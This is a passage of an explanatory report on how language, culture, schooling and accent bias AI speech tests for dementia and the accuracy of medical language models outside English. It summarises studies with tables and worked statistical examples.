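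Milder disease alone can lower a model's AUC. In the earlier worked example, patients averaged 1.2 higher than healthy people on one feature, and the AUC was 0.80. If the patients in a second country are at an earlier stage and average only 0.6 higher, the AUC falls to 0.66, even if language has no effect on the feature.

Access to care also affects who gets a diagnosis. The World Health Organization wants at least half of all countries to diagnose at least half of their people with dementia, a target still far from being met, according to *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely* (Saunders, Haider and colleagues, 2026). Where specialists are scarce, people may reach a clinic only once their symptoms are severe, which would make a model look more accurate there. The Chilean patients don't fit this pattern, perhaps because they attended a specialist memory clinic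 and had 13 years of schooling on average.

Missed diagnoses can also put sick people in the control group. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.80, but one in five controls has undetected dementia. The model scores those people the same way as diagnosed patients, so the measured AUC is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74.

Careful screening of controls prevents this, but the healthiest volunteers may not resemble the people a clinic sees. Saunders and colleagues report from Taiwan that models trained on limited Mandarin datasets may give many false positives in broader populations. They also found that online scams had made people there wary of joining trials, so those who do take part may not be typical of the population.

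### Why are the firefighters coming?

*Cross-Linguistic and Cross-Cultural Effects on Picture Description* (Yoo, Park and Sung, 2026) cites critics who say the Cookie Theft picture, which includes a woman in a dress at a kitchen window, depicts mid-century suburban America and may work less well for people from other backgrounds. *Age-related changes in connected speech production* describes a Turkish study in which a picture designed for Turkish speakers elicited more of the language's distinctive grammar than Cookie Theft did.

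Yoo and colleagues tested the effect of culture with two other pictures. One shows a man stuck in a tree with a cat as firefighters arrive with a ladder. The other is a series of drawings about a boy who refuses to take an umbrella. The participants were 27 Korean and 27 English speakers, all healthy and similar in age and years of schooling.

Each description could receive up to three points for each of ten main ideas. The standard rules deduct a point when a speaker leaves out the subject of a sentence, which is normal in Korean, so the researchers also scored the descriptions without this penalty. Some of the averages below are calculated from the published ones.

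| Picture | English speakers | Korean speakers, standard rules | Korean speakers, adjusted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the tree | 21.8 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Refused umbrella | 25.2 | 20.5 | 23.7 |

The new rules closed about two thirds of the gap on the umbrella story, and the rest could easily be chance (p = 0.19). They made little difference on the cat picture, where the remaining gap was more than one standard deviation. Korean speakers were less likely to mention that the man was trying to rescue the cat or that someone had called the fire department. In one description, the speaker asks "Why are they coming?" after listing a man in a tree, a barking dog and the firefighters.

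Fire departments in Korea rarely rescue pets, so unfamiliarity is a plausible explanation. However, the study did not measure how familiar the scenes were, and a series of drawings may make a story easier to follow than a single picture. The English recordings also came from an existing database, so the examiners may have behaved differently. That would probably have affected descriptions of both pictures, though, and the gap was much larger on one.

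The cat picture was still informative for Korean speakers. Among 17 Koreans with aphasia (language impairment) after a stroke, scores on this picture correlated with general language ability at 0.75. Culture seems to have lowered everyone's score without hiding the differences between mild and severe cases, so a separate threshold for Korean speakers might be enough.

Culture can also matter within one language. Yoo and colleagues describe a study in which Black and white Americans with similar education talked about photographs. The white participants used more words and mentioned more of the content. Some Black participants said that a picnic for two in one photograph was unrealistic for their community, where a large gathering would be more common.

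Unfamiliar scenes may change how people speak as well as what they mention. In *Effects of modality, administration and stimuli on picture descriptions in adults*, Lingscheid (2022) asked 100 healthy adults to describe the Cookie Theft picture and a culturally unfamiliar Indian street scene. They used more varied vocabulary but simpler sentences for the street scene. A model might misclassify the simpler sentences as a symptom. But the scenes also differ in content, so the street scene might draw more varied words even from people familiar with it.

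Recognising objects in a drawing may depend partly on schooling. *Illiteracy and dementia* describes a comparison of 100 illiterate people with 100 professionals. The illiterate participants made errors when naming drawings, and the groups differed significantly on all eight language tests.

### How long people talk

In *Language Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease*, English descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture lasted 71 seconds on average and French ones 44. The two sets of recordings came from different studies, so the gap may not reflect a general difference between English and French speakers. Politeness might play a part, though the difference in length alone is no evidence that it does. A person who thinks it odd to tell a doctor what the doctor can already see may stop after a sentence or two, and a model could misclassify the short answer as a sign of dementia.

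The examiner can also change how much a person says. In those recordings, examiners prompted some participants after a very short answer. In Pérez-Toro's study, examiners were supposed to step in only if someone needed help or stopped before mentioning central details. The researchers cut out the examiner's speech and the silence after it, but they had no data on when or how examiners had intervened.

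Timing features such as pause length depend partly on how long the examiner waits before prompting, because a prompt cuts the pause short. If examiners at one clinic wait ten seconds and those at another wait three, the clinics could record different pauses from similar patients.

### How much does schooling change a test score?

*Population-based norms for the Mini-Mental State Examination by age and educational level* (1993) reports scores from surveys of 18,056 American adults. The median was 29 for people with at least nine years of schooling, 26 for those with five to eight years and 22 for those with four years or fewer. The lowest median is close to the average for the Chilean patients. Age and illness probably explain some of the difference between the schooling groups, since the surveys covered adults of all ages and were not limited to healthy people.

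A Peruvian study avoided much of this problem. *Educational Disparities and Lower Cognitive Performance on MMSE and RUDAS* (Brown, Bustamante‐Paytan and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 healthy adults who had about four years of schooling with 90 who had about 15, matched on age and sex. Those with less schooling scored much lower on the MMSE, even though the two groups had similar brain scans and managed daily life about equally well. The MMSE therefore seems to have underestimated how well the less-schooled group was functioning.

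Literacy matters even among people with very little schooling. Strangmann, Briceño and colleagues (2025), in *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function*, studied about 2,500 older Indians with at most four years of education. They adjusted for years of schooling, age, and several measures of wealth and family background. Among people who spoke only one language, those who could not read and write scored lower by these amounts:

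| Ability | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.53 |
| Planning and attention (executive function) | 0.39 |
| Visual and spatial skills | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.22 |

The gaps remained even though the researchers adapted several tests, for example by letting illiterate people say a sentence instead of writing one. The study deliberately included extra people at high risk of cognitive impairment, so undiagnosed illness could explain some of the difference.

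Reading skill is also a better predictor of MMSE scores than years of schooling. Brucki, Mansur and colleagues (2011), in *Formal education, health literacy and Mini-Mental State Examination*, gave 325 healthy Brazilians a test based on medical instructions and simple numerical information. Scores on this test explained 49.3% of the variation in MMSE scores, compared with 29.8% for years of schooling. Together they explained 49.4%, so years of schooling added almost nothing to the test. The participants were aged 19 to 81, and the analysis did not adjust for age, which may have inflated these figures.

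These effects can distort the diagnosis itself. If researchers use a low MMSE score to help decide who has dementia, as they did for the Pitt corpus, some healthy people with poor schooling may end up in the patient group. A speech model could then seem accurate because it detects signs of poor schooling.

### What matching on years leaves out

The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023*, which tested adults in 31 mostly wealthy countries and economies, suggests that a year of schooling teaches people more in some countries than in others. Matching groups on years of schooling therefore may not match them on what they learned. Chileans with a university or other tertiary education scored lower in literacy than Finns who had finished only upper secondary school. Chilean adults overall averaged 218 points in literacy, compared with 260 across the participating OECD countries, according to the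 OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

School quality may be related to brain health too. *Qualitative and quantitative educational disparities and brain signatures in healthy aging* analysed brain scans from 7,533 people in 20 countries. It measured school quality by each country's results in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. An abstract of the same work, *Biological embedding of educational disparities in aging and neurodegeneration across global settings*, reports that quality had 1.3 to 7.0 times as much influence on the brain measures as years of schooling.

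That comparison is hard to interpret because everyone in a country gets the same quality score, which could be a proxy for national wealth, health care or anything else that differs between countries. Teenagers' recent results are also a poor guide to the schools that older participants attended.

Two smaller studies show that matched groups can still differ. In Yoo's study, healthy Korean and English speakers had almost the same average schooling (13.9 and 14.0 years), but their MMSE scores averaged 28.2 and 29.3, a gap of about one standard deviation. Every Korean score was still normal for the person's age and education by Korean standards.

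Brucki and Nitrini matched their Amazon participants with 65 people in São Paulo on age, sex and schooling. Everyone spoke Portuguese, but the São Paulo group scored 1.4 points higher, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from knowing the date and counting down from 100 by sevens. The researchers suggest that city life gives people more practice with schedules and with making change. Among illiterate participants, the Amazon group was better at copying a drawing of two pentagons.

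The São Paulo group consisted of spouses and caregivers of hospital patients, and nobody examined them clinically. Undetected illness would have lowered their scores, so it can't explain why they did better than the Amazon group. The age matching is harder to judge because the Amazon participants' published mean age of 50.1 and standard deviation of 19.5 can't both be right if, as supposedly was the case, they were all at least 50.

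Pérez-Toro and colleagues dropped 173 people, almost half of those with usable data, to make their groups more similar. Even so, the Chilean patients were on average about six years older than the Chilean controls, while the English-speaking patients and controls differed by less than a year. The Chilean gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but if older people pause more, it may explain some of the timing model's success in Spanish.

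This difference between patients and controls could affect the AUC more than the quality of Chilean schools. Like a change of language, schooling could leave the AUC unchanged if it affected all Chileans equally.

### When adjustment removes the disease

Researchers can adjust a score for schooling by estimating how much schooling changes it and subtracting that effect. The adjustment can be wrong when patients have less schooling than controls. In *Cognitive performance of healthy older adults and individuals with Alzheimer's Disease*, a study of 135 Brazilians, the patients averaged 6.7 years of schooling, significantly fewer than the controls.

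People with little schooling can average lower on a test even when schooling has no effect on their scores, if more of them are patients. As an extreme example, suppose every healthy person scores 20 and every patient scores 12, so a cutoff of 16 separates them perfectly. If 80 of 100 people with little schooling are patients, compared with 20 of 100 people with more schooling, the two groups average 13.6 and 18.4.

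An analyst who attributed this gap to schooling would add 4.8 points to every score in the first group. Its 80 patients would then score 16.8, and the cutoff would miss all of them. Estimating the effect of schooling from healthy people alone would avoid this mistake, because in this example they score 20 in both groups.

Removing the effect of schooling can discard useful information, even when that effect is estimated correctly. Low education is one of the main risk factors for dementia, according to *Literacy Level and Executive Control in Healthy Older Peruvian Adults*, so a model that ignores schooling may predict the disease less well.

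Adjusting for reading skill is also a problem because dementia can impair reading. Brucki and colleagues cite an earlier study in which their reading test worked for people with mild cognitive impairment, but dementia affected the scores. If a patient used to read well and no longer can, the adjustment would raise their MMSE score as if they had always read poorly. Years of schooling are safer to adjust for because they don't change when someone falls ill, though they are a cruder measure of what a person learned.

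## Do second-language speakers get less accurate results from tests in English?

Healthy people who speak a language besides English seem to get more false alarms from AI speech tests for dementia. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 421 healthy people in the UK, who all answered in English. The models wrongly flagged 33.2% of the multilingual speakers and 13.2% of the monolingual speakers. False alarms can cause worry and unnecessary tests. The study could not show whether the models also miss more multilingual patients, because every multilingual participant was healthy.

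### Four communities in Yorkshire

The full study had 1,395 participants, who recorded 263 hours of speech. A virtual agent asked each of them 14 questions online. To test memory, it asked, for example, what had been in the news recently or which school the person had gone to. In two fluency tasks, people listed animals and words beginning with P. They also described pictures and read a text aloud.

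Most of the training data came from monolingual English speakers: 56 with dementia, 150 with mild cognitive impairment and 768 healthy controls. The models assigned each person to one of these three groups, so a false positive is a healthy person labelled as having dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The multilingual participants came from community centres in Sheffield and Bradford.

| Healthy group | People | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
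|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, aged 40 to 55 | 163 | 20 | 12% |
| Monolingual, over 80 | 56 | 9 | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 20 | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 16 | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 18 | 35% |

In total, the models flagged 67 of 202 multilingual speakers and 29 of 219 monolingual speakers. The odds of a false alarm (people flagged divided by people cleared) were 67/135 and 29/190, which gives an odds ratio of 3.25 (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 5.26). Pahar and colleagues estimated the counts from rounded percentages, which is why 18 out of 50 appears as 35%, but an error of one or two people would hardly change the result.

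The models also made more serious errors in one community, labelling 25% of the South Asian speakers in Sheffield as having dementia, compared with 7% of those in Bradford and 4% to 5% of monolingual speakers. Pahar and colleagues link this to the South Yorkshire accent. But these models used only transcripts as input, so an accent could affect the results only through transcription errors. The Somali and Chinese participants, also from Sheffield, got the dementia label much less often (12% and 10%). The difference between the two South Asian groups is about nine people.

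The researchers' training method should have favoured multilingual speakers. For each group in the table, they added four fifths of its members to the training data and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested everyone. All the Somali speakers in the training data were healthy, so a model could have learned to treat a Somali background as a sign of health, much as Hernandez's Parkinson's models seem to have done with language. The false positive rate stayed high anyway, which makes the gap more striking. However, the researchers added only about 43 Somali speakers to the 974 monolingual speakers in the training data, compared with about 130 members of the younger monolingual group when they tested that group.

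### Words or sound?

The false positive rates above come from language models that Pahar and colleagues fine-tuned on transcripts. They also trained two support vector machines, one on word frequencies and one on acoustic features. Across all the questions, the language models and the word-frequency model were significantly less accurate for multilingual speakers (p = 0.002 and p = 0.009, respectively). The acoustic model's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.72).

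The acoustic model still wasn't very accurate. Its accuracy averaged 67% across the six groups, and since everyone was healthy, it wrongly flagged about a third of them. Its false positive rate was similar across the groups, but about as high as the language models' rate for multilingual speakers.

Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, report better acoustic results from the same four community centres. Many of the participants were probably the same people, so this is not independent evidence. Their models chose between only two labels, healthy and impaired, and used the answers to all the questions together. The table shows the share of healthy people each model cleared:

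| Healthy group | Acoustic features | Word-based features | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Somali | 84% | 45% | 51% |
| Chinese | 90% | 58% | 56% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 64% | 56% | 51% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 95% | 51% | 50% |

The acoustic model did not flag 83% of the multilingual speakers, almost as high a share as in the monolingual group. But within the multilingual group, the figure was 95% for South Asian speakers in Sheffield and 64% for those in Bradford, so the model was less accurate for the Bradford community. These percentages also don't show whether the model flags the people it should, because a model that flagged nobody would score 100% in every group.

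The language model cleared only about half of the multilingual speakers, compared with two thirds in Pahar's study. Adding multilingual speakers to the training data may have helped Pahar's models, and Illingworth and colleagues don't mention doing this. The studies also used different labels and transcription software, either of which could explain the difference.

### Which questions caused trouble?

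In Pahar's study, both kinds of word-based model did significantly worse for multilingual speakers on the same five questions: recent news, school, the two fluency tasks and reading aloud. The researchers made 42 comparisons across questions and models, so about two would be significant by chance alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because the two kinds of model agreed, although both used the same transcripts.

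The gap on the questions about news and school may come from what people talked about. Pahar and colleagues looked for the most distinctive words in each group's answers. People with dementia mostly named places, while healthy monolingual speakers also named public figures such as prime ministers. South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A model that had learned to associate place names with dementia could have flagged someone for saying where they went to school. The researchers suggest that such references contribute to the gap, but they didn't test this, for instance by removing place names from the transcripts.

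The fluency tasks can be more obviously unfair when a speaker's first language lacks the sound being tested. Somali has no "p" sound, and one Somali speaker who was asked for words beginning with P answered "Book, bravo, bank, bye, balloon, pants". A program that counts words beginning with P would give this person one point. The missing sound can't fully explain the lower scores, because Illingworth, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a more equitable language‐based automated assessment of cognition*, found that healthy Somali speakers also named fewer animals than monolingual speakers did.

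Fluency tests may be fairer when they use everyday vocabulary. Among the multilingual participants, the correlation between English proficiency and fluency scores was 0.45 for animals but only 0.14 for things you can buy in a supermarket. Illingworth and colleagues point out that people need the names of groceries in daily life. But better English might not remove the disadvantage completely. *Using big data to understand bilingual performance in semantic fluency* cites several studies in which bilingual people named fewer items than monolingual people even in their dominant language, and other studies that found no such difference.

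The gap on the reading task is harder to explain by culture or vocabulary, because everyone reads the same text.

### Did speech recognition cause the gap?

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Pahar and colleagues compared the output of three speech recognition systems with human transcripts and found no significant difference in accuracy between monolingual and multilingual speakers.

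The word-based models used transcripts from a system called NeMo. Its word error rate was 39% for healthy monolingual speakers and between 37% and 43% in the four communities. The transcripts were poor for everyone, but differences this small seem unlikely to explain a false positive rate two and a half times as high.

The evidence is limited because only 14 of the 101 South Asian participants had a human transcript to compare with. Another system, Whisper, had a word error rate of 60% for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy monolingual speakers. Pahar and colleagues found that this difference was also not significant, but it is too large to dismiss. Illingworth and colleagues used Whisper for their transcripts, which may be one reason their word-based features worked worst for Somali speakers.

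Groups with equal error rates can also have different kinds of errors. According to *Beyond WER* (2026), people learning a second language use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and Whisper transcribes only 56% of disfluent words correctly. A dementia model could mistake the fillers that remain in the transcript for a symptom.

### Accents and dialects

Larger studies of speech recognition have found clear differences between accents, even among native speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The software got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips from white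 speakers.

The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so it must have come from pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Dialect seems to matter more than race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American Vernacular English, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. However, only 13 speakers were from Rochester.

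*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in four systems tested in 2022, with error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. Each group had only four people, who read single words aloud in a fixed sentence, so this is not good evidence that the gap has shrunk.

A more recent comparison suggests that progress has been uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap for a typical accent would be smaller, because the comparison used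 the worst-performing accent in each dataset.

The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of them, which covers accents of the British Isles, it has grown again with recent releases. New systems can also be much worse than old ones for a particular accent. In the most extreme case, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points from one system to the next. A clinic that updates its transcription software could therefore make a dementia test less accurate for some patients without changing the dementia model.

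The small differences Pahar found are compatible with these results. Illingworth's participants learned English at age seven on average, so many of them may have had local accents. The high error rate for monolingual speakers also suggests that the recordings were hard to transcribe, which could have hidden the effect of accent.

### Models trained on the Pitt corpus

Pahar and colleagues repeated their test with models trained on the Pitt corpus, using only the participants' descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. These models classified 70% of monolingual speakers and 58% of multilingual speakers as unimpaired. The gap was now significant for the acoustic model (p = 0.04) as well as for the models based on word frequencies (p = 0.0009) and full transcripts (p = 0.004).

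The researchers describe this as a stronger bias. The 12-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap in the main test, but it affects more kinds of model. Among the main test's models, only the language models had shown a significant gap on the same picture, and it was only weakly significant (p = 0.04). The Pitt models may have done worse because the American recordings, unlike the main training data, included nobody from the four communities.

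Background noise is another possible explanation for the acoustic gap. Liu and colleagues showed that models trained on the original Pitt recordings can rely heavily on background noise. Many recordings from the community centres contained noise or other people's voices, so a Pitt model might have responded to those sounds rather than to the accent. Noise is a less likely cause of the gap in the main test, because it should have produced a gap in the acoustic features as well. However, a helper's words could still have ended up in the transcripts.

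### Could it be something other than language?

Age does not explain the main result. The multilingual participants averaged about 50 years old, compared with 48 in the younger monolingual group. That monolingual group had a false positive rate of only 12%, and even monolingual speakers over 80 had a rate of 16%. The Somali group was the youngest, with an average age of 41, and had the highest rate.

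Undiagnosed dementia is not a plausible explanation either, because it is rare at 50. Schooling is harder to rule out, because Pahar and colleagues do not report it, and people who went to school abroad may differ from monolingual speakers in ways other than language.

The participants were also not all second-language speakers. In Illingworth's study, 57 of the 200 people rated their English as a first language, including more than half of the South Asian group in Bradford. The Chinese group had the lowest English ratings but also the lowest false positive rate in Pahar's study. With only four groups, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that limited English is not the only cause. What people talk about and how they pronounce words may also matter.

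The sample probably leaves out those who would have the most trouble with a test in English. The researchers wanted to recruit multilingual people with cognitive impairment, but none they found spoke enough English to complete the test. They also had to accept younger adults because many older people in the communities spoke too little English. The false positive rate could be even higher among the older people who usually attend memory clinics.

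### The standard test has the same problem

Paper tests can be just as inaccurate. Illingworth and colleagues gave their multilingual participants the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a widely used 30-point test, in English. At the standard threshold of 26 points, the test wrongly classified 47.5% of them as impaired. Lowering the threshold to 23 reduced this to 19.5%.

Two tests designed for people from different cultures misclassified far fewer participants, even though everyone took them in English too. The Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale misclassified 3.5% and the Multicultural Cognitive Examination 2%. They avoid tasks such as repeating sentences or subtracting sevens, which depend more on language and schooling. But the study had no patients, so it can't show whether these tests detect dementia as well as the MoCA does.

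The MoCA results also affect how we should interpret another of Pahar's findings. The researchers trained a model to predict MMSE scores, and its typical error was 1.5 points for monolingual speakers but 2.4 for multilingual ones:

| Healthy group | Typical error in MMSE points |
|---|---|
| Monolingual, aged 40 to 55 | 1.65 |
| Monolingual, over 80 | 1.34 |
| Somali | 2.23 |
| Chinese | 1.82 |
| South Asian, Bradford | 2.28 |
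| South Asian, Sheffield | 3.24 |

Only five people in the younger monolingual group had a score to compare with. A bigger problem is that the multilingual participants' "true" MMSE scores were converted from MoCA scores. If the MoCA underestimated their abilities, a model that predicted these scores perfectly would have underestimated them too. The typical error also doesn't show whether the model's predictions were too low or too high.

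### Gaps by age, education and language

Language may not be the largest source of unequal accuracy in speech tests. In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) trained two models on recordings of 2,058 people and compared several patient groups. About 80% of the participants spoke English, most of the others Spanish and about 2% Mandarin. Unlike Pahar's participants, these language groups took the test in different languages.

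The models classified people as healthy, having mild cognitive impairment or having Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the share of people they classified correctly, averaged over the three diagnoses, before any attempt to reduce the gaps. Random guessing would get 33% right.

| Group | Sound and transcript model | Whisper-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 57% | 60% |
| Women | 58% | 60% |
| Aged 80 or over | 46% | 46% |
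| Graduate degree | 46% | 44% |
| English speakers | 57% | 62% |
| Spanish speakers | 45% | 48% |

For younger people, the figure was about 77% to 83%, so the age gap was more than twice as large as the gap between English and Spanish. Among people aged 80 or over, the models recognised only 12% and 14% of those with mild cognitive impairment. Haghbin and colleagues partly blame the first model's acoustic component, which may be sensitive to how voices change with age. But the Whisper-based model, which has a different design, did about as badly. Perhaps the speech of healthy people in their eighties is harder to distinguish from that of people with mild impairment.

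The result for education is less reliable. Few participants had graduate degrees, and the researchers had no education data for 35% of the sample. They estimated the missing values from age, gender and language, so some people may be in the wrong education group.

The Spanish result may reflect the task more than the language. Over 90% of the Spanish speakers read sentences aloud, while the English speakers did a wider range of tasks, including picture descriptions. Whisper's transcripts also had a higher word error rate in Spanish (35%) than in English (13%).

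Both models had learned to diagnose mild cognitive impairment in anyone who spoke Mandarin. Their results for Mandarin speakers looked almost perfect only because all of those speakers had the condition.

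## Do medical language models lose accuracy outside English?

Yes, but the size of the drop depends on the model and the language. In a test published in August 2026, leading commercial models did about as well on medical questions in Spanish as in English, but scored 6 to 13 points lower in Zulu. Many models that anyone can download lost far more accuracy, and some could hardly answer in Zulu at all. Most of the evidence comes from translated questions, which can make a model look better or worse than it would be with real patients.

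### One model for every language

A speech classifier for dementia may learn to detect the disease from a hundred speakers of one language. A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text in many languages. It can use what it learned about malaria from English text to answer a question in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. But it must process Hausa well enough to interpret the question and phrase the answer.

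How well a medical language model works in a given language depends largely on how much text in that language it was trained on. That amount is usually unknown, so researchers classify languages as high-resource or low-resource by how much digital text and annotated data exist. Because the training data probably included some Hausa, a test in Hausa does not strictly measure how well a model applies what it learned in other languages.

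Some models seem to fall back on English. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked at the written reasoning of a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B. The model reasoned in Chinese on all 15 Chinese questions examined, but in English on all seven Thai questions for which it showed any reasoning.

### Where has the gap closed?

*HealMed* consists of 1,000 medical tasks in English and eight other languages. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. In 600 of the tasks, the model answers a multiple-choice question or decides whether one medical statement follows from another. The table shows the share of correct answers for seven of the 14 models, calculated from the published scores on six datasets.

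| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (commercial) | 89% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (commercial) | 89% | 87% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (commercial) | 86% | 86% | 82% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | 77% | 74% | 59% | 48% |
| MedGemma-27B (open, medical) | 77% | 73% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 77% | 75% | 45% | 26% |

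In Spanish, all five commercial models in the HealMed study scored within two points of their English results, a difference that could easily be chance. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a drop of about ten points in European languages. HealMed reuses some of that study's questions, so this gap seems to have mostly closed for the best models.

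Claude Opus 4.8's error rate nearly doubled, from 11% in English to 21% in Zulu. Chen and colleagues report a smaller gap of 1.9 to 5.5 points for the commercial models, but they average Zulu with Swahili and Thai, where the models did better. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out and may have narrowed the gap.

The 14 models lost about as much accuracy in Thai (5.9 points on average) as in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5), even though Thai counts as a lower-resource language here. The amount of available text therefore doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy loss between languages.

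Some of the worst scores are probably low because the model failed to answer in the required form. On one exam set, Qwen3-32B got only one of 75 Zulu questions right when answering without step-by-step reasoning. Guessing among five options would get about 15 right, so the model must often have returned something other than a valid answer.

The three models with extra training on medical text were also less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, where they scored 14 to 21 points lower, on average, than in the six higher-resource languages.

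For the other 400 tasks, the models wrote free-text answers and another language model graded them out of 5. GPT-5.4 did about as well in the lower-resource languages (averaging 4.35) as in the higher-resource ones (4.31). This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results because medical experts checked the automatic grades only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese the two sets of grades hardly agreed (a concordance of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). The grades in Swahili and Zulu could be just as unreliable.

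### Small models in Hausa

The most capable models, often called frontier models, usually need an internet connection. Clinics without a reliable connection may have to use small models that run on an ordinary computer. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five such small models with a frontier model from Google in English and Hausa.

They wrote four questions each about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. For each disease, one question asked for the standard treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous answer, and one asked whether a traditional remedy was enough. In the tuberculosis question that invited a dangerous answer, a patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The right answer is no, because the full course takes six months and stopping early can lead to drug resistance.

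Two fluent Hausa speakers without clinical qualifications scored each answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial or vague answer, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible answer, and −1 for a harmful answer.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, average score | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Small models, harmful answers | 5% | 38% |
| Frontier model, average score | 2.00 | 1.75 |
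| Frontier model, harmful answers | 0% | 0% |

The small models failed in different ways. The smallest, a medical model called MedGemma 4B, timed out on most Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered many of them in Swahili, an unrelated language, and Gemma 2 9B tended to refuse.

The 38% figure depends on what counts as harm. The two raters disagreed about whether 22 answers were harmful, nearly all of them unintelligible or evasive replies to an emergency. Gabriel and colleagues then counted a reply as harmful if it failed to tell someone in an emergency to get urgent help, but did not count unintelligible replies to other questions. This lowered the figure to 25%, still five times the English rate.

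The frontier model's result is much less certain than it looks in the table. Some calls to the model failed, and the published averages imply that it gave only eight of the study's 128 answers, four in each language and all about tuberculosis. A model that gave harmful answers a quarter of the time would still have about a one in three chance of giving none in four attempts.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem is the small models rather than Hausa. HealMed's results in Swahili and Zulu are consistent with this and are based on far more questions. But four answers are too few to show that a frontier model is safe to use in Hausa.

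### Consistency, fairness and admitting ignorance

A model can also become less reliable in ways that exam questions don't measure. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 18 tasks in 15 languages, with 28,800 items in total. They used GPT-4o to write the items from US government health information and its professional translations. The low-resource languages among the 15 were Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

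The table compares high-resource with low-resource languages on three of the tasks. Each figure is an average over the models of that type, calculated from the published scores:

- **Consistency:** how similar a model's answer stays, on a scale up to 1, when a question mentions a risk factor and then rules it out.
- **Refusing to discriminate:** how often the model declines to choose between patients by social group, such as whether a rich or a poor patient should get the last ventilator.
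- **Admitting ignorance:** how often it declines to answer questions about drugs too new to be in its training data.

| Model type | Consistency, high → low | Refusing to discriminate, high → low | Admitting ignorance, high → low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 0.76 → 0.73 | 61% → 56% | 92% → 95% |
| Large open | 0.75 → 0.68 | 48% → 40% | 59% → 55% |
| Small open | 0.66 → 0.56 | 43% → 39% | 40% → 41% |
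| Medical | 0.70 → 0.60 | 36% → 26% | 34% → 55% |

The commercial models did best on all three tasks and were the most consistent across languages. The medical models again did poorly, even though they were built for this subject. Ghosh and colleagues found that models generally did worst in low-resource languages, but the last column shows that this wasn't true of every task. The medical models declined to answer questions about new drugs more often in low-resource languages. They may have been sensibly cautious, or they may have understood less of the question.

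The commercial models in this study were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. The results are therefore more useful for deciding which kinds of problems to test for than for estimating how large the gaps are today.

### In a patient's own words

Even in English, a model that does well on exam questions may do worse when a patient describes the same illness. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 cases from US medical licensing questions and had a language model retell each one as a clinician, as a patient under financial strain, and as a patient who talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. Unlike tests that change a patient's stated race, the retellings did not name a race or an income.

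Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the financial version and 53.1% on the cultural version. They made about 26% more errors in the patients' voices than in the clinician's, and all 12 did worse.

One case involved a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the clinician's version, the patient had no hallucinations. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinician's version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations, from the cultural version. Those models seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient denied seeing any.

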